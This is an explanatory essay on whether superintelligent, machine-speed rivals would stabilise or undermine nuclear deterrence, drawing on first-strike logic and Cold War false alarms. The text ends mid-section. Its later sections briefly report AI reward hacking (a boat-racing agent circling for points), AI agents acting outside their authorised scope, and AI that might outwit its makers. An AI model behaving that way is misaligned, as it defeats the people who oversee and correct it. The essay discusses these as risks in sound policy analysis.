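# Would perfectly rational, machine-speed rivals make deterrence more stable or less?

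## What makes deterrence stable, and what would superintelligent rivals change?

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The nuclear powers have relied on it since the Cold War. In its most extreme form, mutual assured destruction, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, so an attacker would almost certainly be destroyed in return. Human leaders have run this arrangement so far, with some near misses. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would introduce a different kind of decision-maker or adviser, and writers on nuclear strategy disagree about whether that would make war more or less likely.

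People disagree partly because "stable" has more than one meaning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming attack, from a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses something close to the narrow sense in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where stability allows for war but means it should come only by deliberate choice. Under that definition, rivals who never made mistakes could still fight if one of them had a reason to.

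### Two countries and their missiles

Suppose that two hostile countries, Northland and Southland, each have 100 nuclear missiles, each in its own silo. Every missile carries three warheads, one warhead is enough to destroy a silo, and each side knows where all the other's silos are. Northland could fire 34 missiles, destroy all 100 of Southland's, and use its remaining 66 to dictate terms. An opening attack meant to destroy or cripple the rival's ability to retaliate is called a first strike. This one is also a counterforce attack, because it targets weapons and the command system rather than cities. Southland can make the same calculation about Northland. In quiet times neither government may want a war, but in a serious quarrel each has to worry that the other will fire first, and that if it waits it may have nothing left to retaliate with.

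Suppose each country now moves ten of its missiles to submarines that the other cannot find. Northland can still destroy Southland's 90 missiles in silos, but it cannot stop the submarines from sending 30 warheads to its cities. Those submarines, together with the communications that carry their orders, are Southland's second-strike force, the part of its arsenal that would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Although the number of missiles has not changed, neither side now gains by attacking first, even when war looks likely. Strategists call this crisis stability. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape the theory, argued in 1958 that equality between arsenals mattered less than the stability of the balance. He was more concerned about weapons that could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

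The real nuclear powers apply this logic in different ways. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described some of them in a 2026 interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one probably has no meaningful victory. Lalwani listed three ways to defeat a second-strike force. In the example, Northland could locate the submarines and destroy them along with the silos, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop the 30 warheads.

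### What perfect rationality includes

A perfectly rational actor chooses the option with the highest expected value, given its goals and the beliefs it has correctly drawn from the evidence. To find an option's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Northland loses nothing if peace holds and 100 if it absorbs a first strike. If all of Southland's missiles are in silos, Northland loses 10 by striking first, since even a successful attack leaves fallout and enemies. If Southland has its submarines, Northland loses 90 by striking first. Let p be the probability that Southland will attack if Northland waits, so that the expected loss from waiting is 100p. Northland does better to strike when 100p is greater than the loss from striking, which happens when p is above 10% in the silo case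 and above 90% in the submarine case.

In a crisis where the evidence supports a probability of 20%, a perfectly rational Northland attacks if the missiles are in silos and waits if they are on submarines at sea. Its reasoning is flawless in both cases, and only the hardware differs. The calculation is crude, partly because it leaves out Southland's similar calculation about Northland, but it shows that being rational does not necessarily make a state peaceful.

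Perfect rationality does not supply missing facts, common goals or trust. Northland's best estimate of the chance of an attack, given the evidence, may be 20% even though Southland has no intention of attacking. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, treats rational actors as maximisers of expected utility, the same standard as the one above. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, he points out that an agent that values harming its rival for its own sake can be perfectly rational by that standard, though he thinks pure spite unlikely. If Southland promises not to attack, a rational Northland will believe the promise only as far as it can check it, or as far as Southland's own interests make Southland likely to keep it.

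### Reasoning, information and speed

The phrase "superintelligent rivals" combines better reasoning, better information and greater speed, which need not arrive together. A program that detects missile launches in satellite images may be extremely fast without reasoning about an enemy's intentions.

Better reasoning means drawing the right conclusion from the same evidence. If the evidence still supports a 20% chance of an attack and both countries have their submarines, a frightened leader who has not slept for two days may feel 95% sure that an attack is coming, and launch. A perfect reasoner would keep its estimate at 20% and wait. Horowitz lists the errors of tired, angry or undertrained people among the reasons algorithms might outperform humans in war. But if the missiles are back in their silos, a perfect reasoner whose goals contain nothing beyond the costs listed above would strike,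 while a human leader may be unwilling to kill millions on a one-in-five suspicion.

Better information changes the evidence and sometimes the balance of forces. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Navies would then see a century of military science in a decade, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which are to carry American nuclear missiles, is first deployed. In the example, sensors that found all of Southland's submarines would lower Northland's threshold for attack from 90% to 10%. But sensors might also show that Southland's crews are on leave and its warheads are in storage, which would lower the 20% estimate to almost nothing.

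Greater speed changes how much time leaders have for this thinking. Horowitz notes that software that detects a launch sooner could give a leader extra minutes before the missiles land. AI that speeds up conventional war could instead leave leaders less time. A government that feared losing before it could make a decision might adopt a policy of launching on warning, or let field commanders fire without waiting for an order.

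### States that rely on AI, and AI systems as the rivals

The rivals may be states whose leaders depend on very capable AI for warning, analysis and advice. A president or party leadership still makes the decision, so the AI's reasoning matters only to the extent that people believe it and act on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether the president would believe officials who told him that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Horowitz, who considers only AI built for particular tasks, expects psychology and organisational behaviour to matter more here than the technology. He also expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

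In the other setting, the AI systems are themselves the contending parties, with their own goals and the means to pursue them. Clifton analyses this setting and calls the systems AGI (artificial general intelligence). They might have options that no government has, such as letting each other inspect copies of themselves or building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them. The terms of nuclear deterrence fit them only loosely. A first strike on an AI system might be an attack on its data centres, and the system's second-strike force might include a copy running elsewhere.

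The settings can overlap. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, observes that nuclear security depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A state whose AI had goals that conflicted with its own would face a second rival, possibly without knowing it.

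### Where things stand in late 2026

Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the United States, China, Britain and France have said publicly that they will keep AI out of the key decisions. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet-era system. According to the Modern War Institute, it is meant to pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.

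AI is meanwhile entering the work that surrounds the decision. The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications network, whose early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The general in charge of US nuclear forces told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". A February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describes Chinese AI for managing warships and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) for evaluating threats. AI is being integrated into nuclear systems, but the safety frameworks for it are missing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe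 Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026).

No superintelligence exists, and the arrival of one might be hard to notice. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters within weeks, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there is probably no equivalent of those filters for AI, so a government may have to guess whether its rival has built a superintelligence.

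Some writers expect deterrence to hold, or even to become steadier. Clifton doubts that capability alone prevents war, but he notes, as a reason for optimism, that rival AI systems may be much better than humans at proving what they know and binding themselves to promises. *Out of the Loop Again* describes an optimistic case for automation by states. The case rests on the worry, which the paper credits to Lowther and McGiffin, that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave too little time to respond to a first strike, and on the hope that AI will make early warning more accurate. The paper also notes that very few scholars would automate nuclear use itself. Lalwani and Winter-Levy make a more modest claim in the 80,000 Hours interview. They expect AI to find it very hard to defeat second-strike forces, because an attacker would need to find every submarine, truck and silo at the same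 moment while the other side jammed its sensors and put out decoys. They allow that a sudden leap in AI capability could change this.

Others expect AI to give states new reasons to strike, or new ways to start a war by accident. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that reckless use of AI in nuclear operations will add to the uncertainties of deterrence, and that self-improving systems will further raise the risk of catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence could fail through rapid attacks on command systems, the tracking of hidden forces or military decisions made with AI, and suggests that the mere impression that a rival can find one's weapons might be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers a state that alone holds superintelligence and gains a "strategic monopoly" on power. Leaders who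 expected a rival to reach that position might act against it first. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also sees the danger in a large lead. He worries about a counterforce first strike, which he says could begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

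## How has human deterrence come close to failing?

No nuclear-armed state has used its nuclear weapons against another, but declassified papers and the memories of people who served in warning centres, aircraft and submarines describe times when war might have begun without any leader wanting it. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 such cases between 1962 and 2002. In some of the best known, sensors or computers reported an attack that was not happening. In others, one government misread another's intentions, or leaders lost control of people in the field.

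### False alarms

In the autumn of 1960 the United States switched on its first radar station for detecting Soviet missiles, at Thule in Greenland. It was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning of an attack. According to Ray's Air Force history of the radar network, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners wanted scanning radars to sweep the sky and tracking radars to follow individual objects, partly to reduce false alarms. The budget did not cover both, so Thule opened with four scanning radars and no tracking radar. Builders finished the first tracking radar in July 1961.

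On 5 October 1960, within a week of its opening, the radar station at Thule picked up echoes from the moon that appeared to be a possible missile threat. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-enactment, describes more than a hundred objects moving across the pole and officers who considered calling Washington to advise retaliation. But the computers showed no launch point and predicted no impact points. After some minutes, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, decided it was not an attack.

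Accounts differ on how frightening the night was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, covers the episode in a few lines and gives no certainty figure. It records only that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

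By 1979, satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines had extended the warning of a launch from Soviet territory to 25 to 30 minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast allowed much less warning. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. A radar had actually detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom said afterwards that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

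Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later secretary of defense. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then calls again to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski believes the president will have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He is a minute from phoning President Carter when Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems show nothing.

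Harold Brown, the defense secretary, gave Carter a much calmer account, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations. By Brown's account, they ruled the attack false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time needed to rule it false at eight minutes.

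Gates published his second-hand account in 1996, and his total of 2,200 missiles does not match the 1,400 in another collection from the National Security Archive. Brown's account, written within two weeks, is probably a better guide to what the officers did, although he was also defending a system he was responsible for. Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

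At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. After another interval, the Pentagon's screens showed an attack from submarines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that the officers had disbelieved the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

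A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff saw nothing wrong. When engineers recreated the conditions on 6 June to find the fault, they set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

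People who studied these alarms disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines protected them from a surprise attack without committing anyone to launching one. Wainstein and colleagues point out that a commander can recall a bomber after take-off, unlike a missile. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

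Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied why organisations fail to prevent accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. An alarm during a missile test was plausible. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough to bring in senior officers, and one of them, less than three months before the chip failed, came from real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired in training. In the late 1970s, American war plans also came to include launch under attack, which means firing one's missiles on warning, before the incoming ones land. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack first.

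The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983. In a bunker south of Moscow, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and any missiles would still have been beyond the range of ground radar. He later said he reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The radars then detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

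Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, so a report of an attack would not necessarily have caused a war. But it would have reached them less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad.

Relations were much better on 25 January 1995, when Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, it looked on Russian radar like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was a more plausible opening move than five had been in 1983, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Russia's leaders would have had perhaps ten minutes to respond. According to the Arms Control Association, President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated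 his mobile nuclear command system because of the launch. Further tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Some specialists suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the emergency.

### Misreading a rival

A rival's intentions are harder to check than a warning system's readings, which can be compared with another sensor's. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe about a rival and see its behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. A government that knows its own aims are defensive also tends to assume that the rival knows this. When the rival reacts with fear, the government mistakes the fear for hostility, and its response frightens the rival further.

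Jervis thought some of this was rational. Most evidence about intentions is ambiguous, and nobody can interpret it without some prior idea of what the rival is like. Two sensible people with different prior ideas can read the same troop movement in opposite ways. Jervis considered people irrational when they held on to a belief that the evidence should have changed. A perfect reasoner would avoid that mistake, but it could still misread ambiguous evidence.

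Five days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In a memorandum to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply Washington approved was gratuitously insulting, and Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". Odom had some evidence for his view, since the Soviet news agency was by then repeating Brezhnev's line in public. But Brezhnev could have been both frightened and trying to score a point.

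A much larger dispute of this kind concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared that these could hit their command centres with only minutes of warning. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been telling its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Those instructions gave officers a reason to report anything that looked like a sign, whether or not they believed it.

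During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe. Soviet aircraft had been grounded for a week when, on 9 November, photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

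American officials later disagreed about how dangerous the 1983 Soviet war scare had been. In 1984, analysts led by the CIA judged that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The board's secret report became public only after a 12-year campaign by the National Security Archive, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

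Historians are still divided. Nate Jones, who edited a collection of the documents, believes that the danger was real. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, that Moscow recognised that it was watching an exercise. They disagree partly about how to interpret the alert. A government that feared an attack might put armed fighters on a runway, but so might a careful air force whose opponent was holding an exercise nearby. Scholars still cannot agree after decades of study with access to many of the files, so better reasoning alone would probably not have settled the question in a week, though reliable evidence of what the Soviet leaders believed might have.

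### Faulty command in the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. By 27 October both President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were looking for a way to end the crisis peacefully. Two events that day, which neither leader had ordered, could have stopped them from finding one.

The first involved the Soviet submarine B-59, one of four sent towards Cuba. The American crews hunting them did not know that each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make B-59 surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the explanation apparently never reached the submarine. Its crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact with home. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already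 have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm him down.

Most of the details are disputed. The captain of one of the other submarines doubted Orlov's story. In a talk in the 1990s, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and Savitsky believed he was under attack. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four submarines had authority to launch a nuclear attack without central command. According to other accounts, the crews needed an order from Moscow. It is therefore uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing and whether doing so would have violated his orders.

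On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft from Alaska to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed deep into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him, armed because of the crisis with nuclear air-to-air missiles, as Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety*. The two groups of fighters never met, and Maultsby, out of fuel, glided back to Alaska.

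Maultsby's flight is well documented, but there is little record of how it affected Soviet leaders while he was still in the air. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy learned of the flight only after it had gone wrong. Better reasoning in the White House or the Kremlin would not have helped Maultsby, who could not see the stars to navigate, or a submarine captain unable to receive messages from Moscow.

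### Causes and rescues

The table lists what ended each incident and whether better reasoning, better data or more time would have prevented it. The answers about prevention are judgements about what would have happened, and the entries for Able Archer and B-59 depend on disputed evidence.

| Case | Better reasoning? | Better data? | More time? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | No | Yes: filtering out lunar echoes | No | Human doubt, prompted by the missing impact points |
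| Test data at NORAD, 1979 | No | Yes: keeping test data out of the live system | No | Other sensors that showed no attack |
| Chip fault, 1980 | No | Yes: checking outgoing messages | No | Other sensors, and officers' doubt about erratic numbers |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | Yes: telling sunlight from rocket engines | No, but it would have let the radars decide | Human doubt, then radar |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Perhaps | Yes: knowing what the other side believed | Probably not | American restraint and the end of the exercise, if there was real danger |
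| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No | Yes: passing on Norway's notice | No, but it would have eased the pressure | Further tracking by radar |
| B-59, 1962 | Perhaps: the captain was exhausted | Yes: contact with Moscow and knowledge of the signals | Perhaps | Human doubt, and luck that Arkhipov was aboard, if Orlov was right |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | No | Yes: reliable navigation | No | Luck: the fighters never met |

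Better data would have helped in every case, and much of it could have been provided without anything like superintelligence. Someone in Moscow could have forwarded Norway's letter. After the American alarms, NORAD built a separate site for testing its computers and added a display of its outgoing messages. Reasoning mattered more than data to how the incidents ended. Petrov and the officers at NORAD asked whether a real attack would look like the one on their screens, and a machine that took over their work would have to make the same judgment. More time would have prevented few of these incidents, but the minutes people had let them compare one sensor with another.

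All eight cases ended without war, which limits what anyone can infer from them. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all eight would have been about 43% (0.9⁸). If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have been about 92%. Avoiding war in all eight would be unsurprising in either case, so it cannot show whether the safeguards were excellent or the world was fairly lucky. A war would also have destroyed many of the witnesses and files, so the surviving record was likely to be one in which human doubt succeeded.

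The number of cases is also unknown. The public did not learn of another American false alert, in May 1980, for decades, and much of the Soviet record is still closed. The count also depends on the definition. Bennett, in a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, lists 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and separately 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. People made the final judgement in all of the cases above, so there is no machine record to compare with theirs.

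## Would machines escape the failures of organizations?

Norway's letter about its 1995 rocket never reached the Russian radar crews because it went astray inside a large organisation, as often happens. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed about how dangerous such failures are. They were debating whether more countries should have the bomb, but their disagreement also matters for machines because it concerns how far deterrence depends on the competence of whoever runs it.

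### Fear and routine

Waltz (1981), in an earlier paper also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that governments are careless about wars they expect to be easy. Britain and France thought in 1853 that they could easily beat Russia, and they entered the Crimean War hurriedly, with vague plans. He argued that nuclear weapons make states "exceedingly cautious" because any government, even a bad one, can see that it might lose everything. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a National Interest review of the later book, quotes his view that the weapons induce caution "especially in weak" states. He thought that if nuclear war did break out, a few warheads would probably frighten both sides into stopping.

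If Waltz is right, superintelligence would add little to deterrence. It takes no special intelligence to work out what a hundred warheads would do to a country, and human leaders already know.

Sagan doubted that governments act as single decision-makers. Officers and officials follow set routines, and they look after their own service's budget and standing as well as the country's safety. He compared this view with the record on three requirements of deterrence: nuclear states must not attack a rival preventively while its arsenal is small, must build forces that can survive a first strike, and must not fire by accident or without authority.

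Sagan found that senior American officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and that civilian presidents refused to start one. He also argued that military services, left to themselves, often neglect survivable forces. The US Navy's leaders at first showed little enthusiasm for missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the American arsenal. A defender of Waltz can answer that the preventive war never happened and the submarines did get built. Sagan replies that civilians outside the services forced both outcomes, and that a new nuclear state under military rule might have no such civilians.

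### Normal accidents

Sagan's account of accidental war drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetable error before it spreads.

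At Three Mile Island, a pump stopped and closed valves blocked the backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, while a control panel light made it look closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable alone, but nobody had trained for the combination.

Adding safeguards can make this worse, since every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In the 1960s SAC kept a B-52 bomber in the air near the Thule radar so that, if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the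 base, or if there had been a nuclear explosion, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber monitoring it at once, much as it would have in a Soviet attack.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that run dangerous machinery with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, sailors train constantly, several people watch every landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck is allowed to stop one. The Berkeley group thought such habits let some organisations perform far better than Perrow's theory suggests.

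Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow, because those forces had never caused an accidental war. But he found more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and found that commanders tended to play them down instead of learning from them. La Porte objected that his own group had described how some organisations manage risk and had never promised freedom from accidents. Both sides accept that discipline reduces accidents, but they disagree about how close to zero it can bring them.

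Even a near-zero risk of failure may be too high when the failure is nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the Waltz-Sagan debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The remark is fair about the stakes, but it doesn't show that Sagan's estimate of the risk is correct. Waltz's supporters could add that a world without nuclear weapons would have had its own wars.

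### Do leaders behave as the theory predicts?

Another dispute concerned the leaders themselves. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein attacked rational deterrence theory, which predicts that a state will hold back when its rival's threat is credible and attacking would likely do it more harm than good. They relied mostly on close studies of crises in which a state attacked anyway. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 after persuading themselves that Britain would not fight for them. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was stronger. Lebow and Stein found that intense pressure at home or abroad led leaders to see the evidence they wanted to see, and that threats sometimes made them more desperate.

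Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), objecting mainly to how its critics chose cases. A historian might study five failures of deterrence and find wishful thinking in every one, but that wouldn't explain the failures if leaders were just as wishful in the 95 confrontations where deterrence held. Achen and Snidal also said that the theory predicts what states do, not what leaders think. Leaders can act as it predicts without making its calculations, just as a cyclist stays upright without solving equations. They thought statistical work covering both successes and failures was a better test, and they valued case studies mainly as a source of ideas.

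Lebow and Stein answered that nobody can count the successes reliably. A state that does not attack may have been deterred, or it may never have planned to attack. They later reviewed a well-known set of 54 cases assembled by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, and they rejected most of them as examples of deterrence. Their objection to the statistics is strong, but it does not remove the bias in their own sample.

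If leaders already behave roughly as the theory predicts, replacing their judgement with a perfect reasoner's would change little. If wishful thinking causes wars, an adviser free of it could prevent some of them, if leaders listened. Such an adviser might have helped Argentina's junta. Egypt's case is less clear, because Waltz cites the same 1973 attack as an example of political logic leading a country to fight without expecting military victory. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and Egypt eventually recovered the Sinai peninsula, so a perfect reasoner in his place might also have attacked.

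### One decision-maker or many parts

Some of the problems Sagan describes would disappear if a single AI system ran a country's deterrent. It would have no career to protect and no rival service to outmanoeuvre, and it could not misunderstand its own orders. *AI Nuclear Winter or AI That Saves Humanity?*, a book chapter on deterrence, raises the hope that AI could prevent an accidental launch by reducing the influence of emotion and bad inferences on decisions in a crisis.

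Real systems would probably be less unified. A missile submarine stays hidden partly by avoiding radio transmissions, so a central AI could not supervise it continuously. The navy would have to put a copy of the AI aboard or leave human officers there with instructions, and either would be acting on old information, as the crew of B-59 were in 1962. Different contractors would still supply the radars, satellites and telephone lines, and people would still maintain them. When those people made mistakes, the AI would mistake the resulting bad data for facts about the world.

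Human overseers would add further problems. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators in the loop. An operator who has seen a system work a thousand times has little reason to doubt it the next time, and may have only seconds to question it. Overseers would trust a very capable AI even more, and would be less able to tell when it was wrong.

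Machines can also form an accident-prone system without people. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. The programs belonged to different firms and reacted to one another faster than anyone could follow. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling. Superintelligent systems would foresee many interactions that those simple programs could not, but each would also have to predict rivals as capable as itself.

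Machines might have parochial interests too. Engineers train many AI systems by rewarding them for a measurable score, which may not match what the engineers want. In a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race. An early-warning AI rewarded chiefly for never missing an attack might raise too many false alarms, just as an air force might if it feared blame for missing one. Perfect rationality would not correct this, because the machine would be pursuing the goal it had. A machine might also exceed its orders. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

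States would also build their existing ideas about war into the systems. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, asks whether more AI would bring more stability, as Waltz believed more nuclear weapons could. She reviews claims that AI could detect threats more reliably, help leaders practise for crises and check compliance with treaties. She argues that these benefits require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. She is particularly concerned about systems that work as their makers intended and still misread a rival. Russian doctrine, for example, treats deterrence as a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence an opponent by military and other means. An American system that had learned a narrower idea of deterrence might mistake a Russian warning for preparation to attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no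 claim about what Russia has installed, but she identifies a source of error that would remain even without rivalry between services.

### Copies with the same mistakes

The officers who stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 compared separate sources of information. A state that relied on AI might try to get the same protection by having several systems examine each warning. How much that helps depends on how independent the systems' errors are.

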